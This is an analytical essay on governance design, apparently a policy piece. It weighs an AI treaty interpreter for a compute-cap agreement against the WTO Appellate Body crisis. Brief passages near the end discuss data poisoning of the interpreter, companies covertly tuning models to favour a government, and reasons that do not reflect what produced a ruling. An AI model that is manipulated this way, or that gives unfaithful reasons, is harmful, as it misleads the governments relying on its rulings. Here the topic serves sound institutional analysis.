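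State A argues that engineers call each continuous training job a "run", and that drafters who wanted to cap a model's total could have written "total". State B replies that any developer could then avoid the cap by splitting its training into enough runs. The zeroing dispute raised much the same question of whether to judge the parts separately or together, and both sides have respectable arguments here too.

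The interpreter rules for State B. It relies on the principle of effectiveness, which *Treaty-Following AI* describes as preferring the reading that lets a treaty have its proper effect when two readings are possible. State A has to withdraw its best model.

### Overreach, whether or not it happened

There is about a 90% chance that State A would accuse the interpreter of inventing an obligation. The United States made similar complaints about the Appellate Body's rulings on zeroing, public bodies and safeguards. On each issue, the Appellate Body chose a reading of silent or ambiguous text that hurt industries with political influence.

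The Appellate Body episode predicts that states' reactions to an AI interpreter will depend more on how much its rulings harm their interests than on the quality of those rulings. Accuracy gives an interpreter limited protection, since Gambia attacked a court that was acting within an explicit mandate. A record of success gives little more. When Van den Bossche (2021) reviewed 25 years of successful dispute settlement in *The Demise of the WTO Appellate Body*, the continuing crisis had already closed the tribunal on which he had served.

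Governments could authorise gap-filling in advance. *Law-Following AI 3* sketches an agreement between two AI companies under which any ambiguity "shall be resolved in favor of more constraints" on their AI agents and on the companies themselves. If a treaty had such a clause, State A would lose under a rule it had signed. The 2024 WTO reform text favoured the opposite approach and would have required the complaining government to show that the treaty contained the commitment.

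Either rule would make rulings easier to predict, and the choice between them should depend on the treaty. Resolving doubt in favour of more constraint makes more sense in an agreement to limit a shared danger than in one that balances exporters against importers. But a losing government could still argue about when the rule applies. State A would say that "training run" plainly means one job, so there is no ambiguity to resolve. The United States and the Appellate Body had that kind of argument for years over whether the Anti-Dumping Agreement had more than one permissible meaning.

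### From judges to updates, money and computing power

Conflict over an AI interpreter would probably move from its rulings to whatever needs the parties' periodic consent. At the WTO this was the appointment of judges. Creamer, in *From the WTO's Crown Jewel to Its Crown of Thorns*, points out that governments had blocked appointments before, but not to shut the tribunal down. Zimbabwe, however, had already done something similar in southern Africa.

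An AI interpreter would need consent more often than a judge does. Governments would have to choose the model, approve its updates, pay for it and supply the computing power. One government could withhold agreement on any of these decisions.

A state could also control an AI interpreter more directly. States influence human agents mainly by threatening them with consequences, but, as *Treaty-Following AI* observes, an AI system depends completely and immediately on access to computing infrastructure. If State A hosted the interpreter, or if one of its companies had built it, State A might not need the treaty's procedures. It could restrict the export of the model or order the company to end the contract.

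Pressure on individuals would change too, because a model has no career to protect, unlike an Appellate Body member hoping for a second term. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues more generally that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. But the company that makes the model has contracts to protect and a government to answer to, and it could train the next version to rule more cautiously against that government. Other governments might never notice the change, whereas European judges who became more deferential at least left dissenting opinions behind.

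The probability is about 75%. It isn't higher because no EU government has used its veto over judges to empty the European Court of Justice, where outgoing judges stay until they are replaced. An AI treaty with the same rule would be a much less attractive target for a blockade.

### Grievances that build up faster

If treaty parties had no usable way to override an AI interpreter, there is about a 70% chance that unresolved complaints would accumulate. WTO members never adopted an authoritative interpretation or a compromise on zeroing, and American complaints built up for two decades.

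An AI interpreter could make rulings even harder for governments to correct, because it would issue them faster. The Appellate Body issued about 140 reports in 24 years, roughly six a year, and governments could not keep up with correcting even those. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would settle alleged violations in hours or days, because AI develops too quickly for anything slower. It gives the decision to a council of governments, using procedures borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention. If an AI system made the rulings at that pace instead, an assembly of diplomats that met twice a year would face hundreds of interpretations it had never discussed.

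Most governments that lost at the WTO went on supporting the Appellate Body, so complaints do not always lead to collapse. An override is useful only if the winner cannot veto it. The three NAFTA governments could correct their arbitrators because the investors who benefited had no vote. In the compute treaty, State B benefits from the ruling and has a vote, so an override that required consensus would not help State A.

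### Rebuilding without the largest state

If renewing an AI interpreter requires every state's consent, any one state can disable it by refusing, and a major power can withstand the resentment that follows. The chance that a major power would refuse is perhaps 60%, and not higher because it would also lose the interpreter's help against other states. If one did refuse, there is about a 60% chance that some of the remaining states would build a replacement.

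Trade provides two examples of rebuilding. One is the MPIA, which is still recruiting members. The Jakarta Post reported in November 2026 that the WTO's Director-General was urging Indonesia, which had appealed into the void, to join. The other followed the lapse of the ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions in March 2026. By May, 60 of the WTO's 166 members had agreed to a permanent ban among themselves, the Mail & Guardian reports. *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (McLoone, 2026) reported that the full membership was no closer to a decision in October. The southern African governments, by contrast, did not rebuild their tribunal without Zimbabwe.

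A replacement would be much less useful for AI than for trade. When two governments join the MPIA, each gains a reliable way to settle disputes with the other, whatever the United States does. If State A leaves the compute treaty and trains ever larger models, the other nine could keep the interpreter running, but they would be held to the cap without getting the safety they wanted. Some would probably raise their own limits to keep up.

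### Who gains while the interpreter is off

If an AI interpreter were interrupted, the default rule in the meantime would decide which side benefited. This is about 95% likely, since it is close to a matter of logic. At the WTO, the default rule favoured defending governments, which could block a ruling by appealing into the void.

A default that favours one side changes governments' incentives but does not determine what every government does. Not every defendant took advantage of the blockade. The WTO said in March 2026 that over the previous two years members had adopted panel reports in five disputes without an appeal, and the parties had resolved eight others themselves.

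In the compute treaty, State A would gain if rulings lost their force whenever the interpreter stopped working. Keeping the last ruling in force would protect the cap, but it would tempt State B, which had won, to refuse to renew the interpreter so that nobody could reconsider the ruling. A safer default would keep the ruling in force and let a temporary tribunal hear requests to change it, so that neither side would gain much from an interruption.

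An interruption would also be more dangerous than in trade. The draft superintelligence treaty sets short deadlines to encourage governments to wait for a ruling before taking their own "Protective Actions". Without an interpreter, there would be no ruling to wait for. A government that believed a rival was building a dangerous model would probably be less patient than an exporter waiting for a decision on steel duties.

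### Consistency without a precedent

A government that lost a case would probably (about 70% likely) argue that the interpreter was making law by ruling consistently, as the United States did when it attacked the Appellate Body's "cogent reasons" test.

Governments could forbid an AI interpreter to consult its earlier rulings, but the same model, given the same text and similar facts, would still tend to reach the same answer. When panels disagreed with the Appellate Body about zeroing, their disagreement was good evidence that the text was ambiguous. With a single model, no fresh panel would be there to disagree. Every developer that trained in stages would know it would lose, though no government had agreed to that rule. If the model's answers did vary, losing governments would call them arbitrary.

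The interpreter could also reinforce its own influence. *Treaty-Following AI* advises human lawyers to limit their use of AI to interpret international law, to avoid "self-reinforcing interpretative loops". An interpreter whose later versions learned from its own published rulings would be in such a loop. Its reading of "training run" in the first case might survive several model changes without anyone re-examining it.

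### What an AI interpreter could do better

Governments could test an AI interpreter before signing the treaty, which they could never do with the Appellate Body. They could give the model they intended to appoint a draft of the treaty and several hundred hypothetical disputes, then read its rulings.

*Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) proposes a useful format for such tests. When a text is ambiguous, the AI system should name the ambiguous phrase and state at least two readings as specific claims. If the answer depends on missing information, it should ask a specific question. For the compute treaty, the system would report that "training run" could mean one job or all the training that goes into a model, and that the choice matters for models trained in stages. The negotiators could then choose a reading before anyone knew which state it would disadvantage.

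Such phrases can be found systematically. When He and colleagues had a model rewrite unclear rules, they showed it the scenarios that had caused the most disagreement, with a score for each. Negotiators could do the same with draft articles, as long as lawyers checked that the revisions had not changed what the parties agreed to.

Testing would work best on gaps that negotiators left by accident. If the negotiators of the Subsidies Agreement left "public body" undefined on purpose, a test that forced them to choose a definition might have prevented an agreement. Testing also can't cover disputes that nobody has imagined. Methods of training AI models will change during the life of a treaty, much as China's entry into the WTO changed the importance of the rules on state-owned companies.

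Some of the American procedural complaints would be easier to prevent with an AI interpreter. A model does not retire or take another job, so governments could approve it without a fixed term. The compute treaty limits approval to four years, so governments would still need a rule on unfinished cases to avoid repeating the argument over Rule 15. A model could also meet deadlines, since it could read the submissions and draft a ruling within a day, though inspections and hearings would still take time.

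Caputo adds that people can often explain and correct an algorithm more easily than a human decision-maker. That helps when everyone agrees that the algorithm has made a mistake. In the compute case the parties would disagree about whether it had, and a model that is easy to correct is also easy to tamper with.

### New grounds for complaint

Governments could distrust an AI interpreter because of where it was made. They fought over the nationalities of the Appellate Body's seven members even though the members came from different countries, and a single model would usually be the product of one company, subject to one government's laws. No rule like the DSU's requirement that members be "unaffiliated with any government" could change that. Joint inspection could reduce the suspicion. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that companies in other fields have let foreign governments examine their source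 code at secure facilities. However, a bias in a trained model is much harder to find than hidden instructions in ordinary code.

The parties might instead appoint several models from different countries and decide by majority vote. The models should probably vote without discussing the case, although Appellate Body members exchanged views before every ruling. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which models often abandoned correct answers after reading other models' reasoning, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Separate votes would avoid that problem but produce split decisions, and governments would argue over which models belonged on the panel.

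After any ruling by an AI interpreter, the losing government could object that the stated reasons were not what led the model to its decision. The reasons a model gives do not always match what produced its answer, and nobody can yet prove such an objection wrong. The Appellate Body also kept its members' individual views secret, but other governments could at least assume that the people who signed a report had been persuaded by something like its reasoning.

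Governments could also try to influence the model through the text it processes. *Treaty-Following AI* describes research in which planting false material in training data worked regardless of dataset size, and larger models were more susceptible. The treaty could make the interpreter harder to manipulate by limiting it to an authenticated set of documents. The parties would then have to agree on what went into the set, and agree again whenever they added new evidence of how governments applied the treaty.

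Obsolescence is the most serious of these problems, because it brings back the question of appointments. AI companies replace their models often, and an old model may be vulnerable to new kinds of manipulation and may misunderstand training methods that its makers had never seen. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses locking certified models against changes, which would stop a government from secretly altering the interpreter but would also make it become outdated sooner. Eventually the parties would have to approve a successor, and a government with a grievance could refuse.

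### Would a more faithful interpreter have prevented the blockade?

The answer depends on which explanation of the blockade is right.

| Explanation of the blockade | Would a more faithful AI interpreter help? | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
| The Appellate Body overreached | Yes, if the parties agree on what faithful means | Instructions on gaps and deference, tested before signature |
| The United States lost too many trade remedy cases | Only where the text favours the United States | Narrower obligations for sensitive industries |
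| The United States is competing with China | Little, since one rival's gain is the other's loss | Rules that both rivals still want after losing a case |
| Members could not correct rulings | Somewhat, by making fewer errors | An override that the winner cannot veto |
| A powerful state dislikes any binding court | No | Advice instead of final rulings, or binding decisions on single disputes only |

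Even the first row is less encouraging than it looks. Van Damme (2017) found in *Application of the Judicial Trilemma to the WTO Dispute Settlement System* that a limited number of members saw the Appellate Body as their agent, without all the powers of an international court, while most wanted to maintain the system's authority. An AI interpreter faithful to either group's idea of the job would have disappointed the other, and improving the model would not have solved this.

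The MPIA offers a small test of the overreach explanation. In 2022 its arbitrators took a deferential approach to anti-dumping measures, close to what the United States had demanded. Howse thinks they arguably handled this better than the Appellate Body, which in his view had ignored the provision on deference. The United States has not joined. This is weak evidence that faithful interpretation was not enough, because one award about frozen fries was unlikely to settle American doubts and the MPIA still produces binding appeal rulings. Kanth reported in September 2025 that American explanations had also shifted towards sovereignty.

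There is evidence that both overreach by the Appellate Body and dislike of binding courts contributed to the blockade, and a faithful AI interpreter would address only the overreach. It would probably have prevented the arguments over late reports and unnecessary findings, and might have let the United States keep some forms of zeroing. A government that objected to being bound at all would have found other reasons to refuse.

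### Renewal by consensus

Suppose that renewing the interpreter requires consensus, and that each member independently blocks with probability *p*. With *n* members, renewal succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%:

| Members | Renewal by consensus succeeds | Renewal succeeds unless three-fourths object |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | Practically always |
| 62, as in the MPIA | 54% | Practically always |
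| 166, as in the WTO | 19% | Practically always |

Even ten members would have only about a 60% chance of getting through five renewals in a row.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because allies object together and one ruling can anger several governments at once. If the WTO's 166 members acted as 20 independent blocs, each with a 1% chance of blocking, renewal would succeed 82% of the time. The 19% figure also does not fit the WTO's history, because the DSB filled Appellate Body vacancies by consensus for more than 20 years, if sometimes late. In ordinary times the chance that any given member would block must have been far below 1%.

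Then one member began to block every time. That was enough to prevent consensus, because consensus is never more likely than the consent of the least willing member. If State A has a 60% chance of blocking and nobody else would ever block, renewal succeeds 40% of the time, whether the treaty has two members or 166. A small membership is safer only if it leaves out the states most likely to object, and for a compute treaty those may be the states whose participation matters most.

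### The compute dispute under two renewal rules

If decisions require consensus, the dispute might run as follows. The interpreter rules against State A in the second year. State A proposes a definition under which each job is a separate training run, and State B, which wants its rival capped, refuses. In the fourth year the interpreter's approval comes up for renewal, and State A announces that it cannot agree until the other members address its concerns. They offer a declaration that the interpreter must not add to anyone's obligations. State A answers that the treaty already contained that rule and the interpreter broke it, and without State A's agreement the approval lapses.

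The outcome depends on the default. If rulings lose their force, State A keeps its model and has no reason to negotiate. If the old interpreter stays in place until the members approve a successor, State A gains nothing at first, but it can keep refusing to approve one while the old interpreter becomes outdated.

Under the other rule, renewal succeeds unless three-fourths of the members object, which means eight members in a treaty of ten. If only State A and two allies object, the interpreter continues. The WTO uses a stronger version of this rule for setting up panels. On 24 November 2026 the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel on American tariffs, but as Veja's *EUA barram avanço de ação brasileira contra tarifaço de Trump na OMC* (2026) explains, it cannot block a second request alone. It can still block appointments to the Appellate Body alone, as many times as it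 likes.

| Renewal rule | If approval lapses | State A's likely response | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Rulings lose force | Refuse to renew | State A keeps its model, and nobody can enforce the cap |
| Consensus | The old interpreter stays | Refuse to renew, and wait | The cap holds until the interpreter is out of date |
| Renewal unless three-fourths object | Lapse is very unlikely | Comply, defy the ruling or withdraw | The interpreter survives, but the treaty may not |

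Renewing the interpreter unless three-fourths of members object protects it too well in some circumstances. If each of 166 members independently had a 70% chance of objecting, renewal would still succeed about 92% of the time. Most governments could want to replace the interpreter and be unable to. A simple-majority threshold would be easier to defend, since it would stop one state from shutting down the system without keeping in place an interpreter that most members no longer trusted.

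No voting rule can stop a dissatisfied state from leaving a treaty. Trump threatened in 2018 to leave the WTO, but the United States had little need to, because blocking Appellate Body appointments gave it much of what it wanted and let it keep its trading rights. A treaty that closes off that option makes withdrawal more likely, and losing a leading AI developer would do more damage than losing the interpreter. This is the best argument for giving a dissatisfied state some lawful way to change a ruling it objects to.

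### Overriding the interpreter

The WTO's mistake was to give its members a nearly unusable power to correct the law and an easy way to stop the judges. An AI treaty could instead make it hard for one state to stop the interpreter and fairly easy for the members to change an interpretation.

The treaty could let two-thirds of its members replace a reading for future cases while leaving the original ruling in force between the parties. State A could then change the definition of "training run" by persuading seven of the ten members, without needing State B. But a majority might use interpretation to rewrite the minority's obligations. During the Uruguay Round, the United States reportedly feared that developing countries would do this. Requiring the majority to include the largest AI developers would reduce that danger, but it would also give each of them a veto over changes to the law, though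 no longer over the interpreter's existence.

Gap-filling could also be temporary. A ruling on a point the text left open would bind the parties to that case, but would stop guiding later cases after two years unless a majority of members confirmed it. The reading of "training run" would either lapse or become a rule that governments had adopted. Developers would face some uncertainty in the meantime.

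Having member states confirm an AI's interpretation would answer the complaint that a machine had made the law, but it would not necessarily satisfy the losing state. Most WTO members would probably have confirmed the ban on zeroing, so the United States would still have lost, although it could no longer have said that nobody had consented to the rule.

Governments could also keep the final decision with people, as *Treaty-Following AI* recommends. The AI system would then draft rulings within hours, and a human tribunal would confirm or reject them. The tribunal could correct an unreliable model, but governments would have to appoint its members, so it would need the same protection against a single state blocking appointments.
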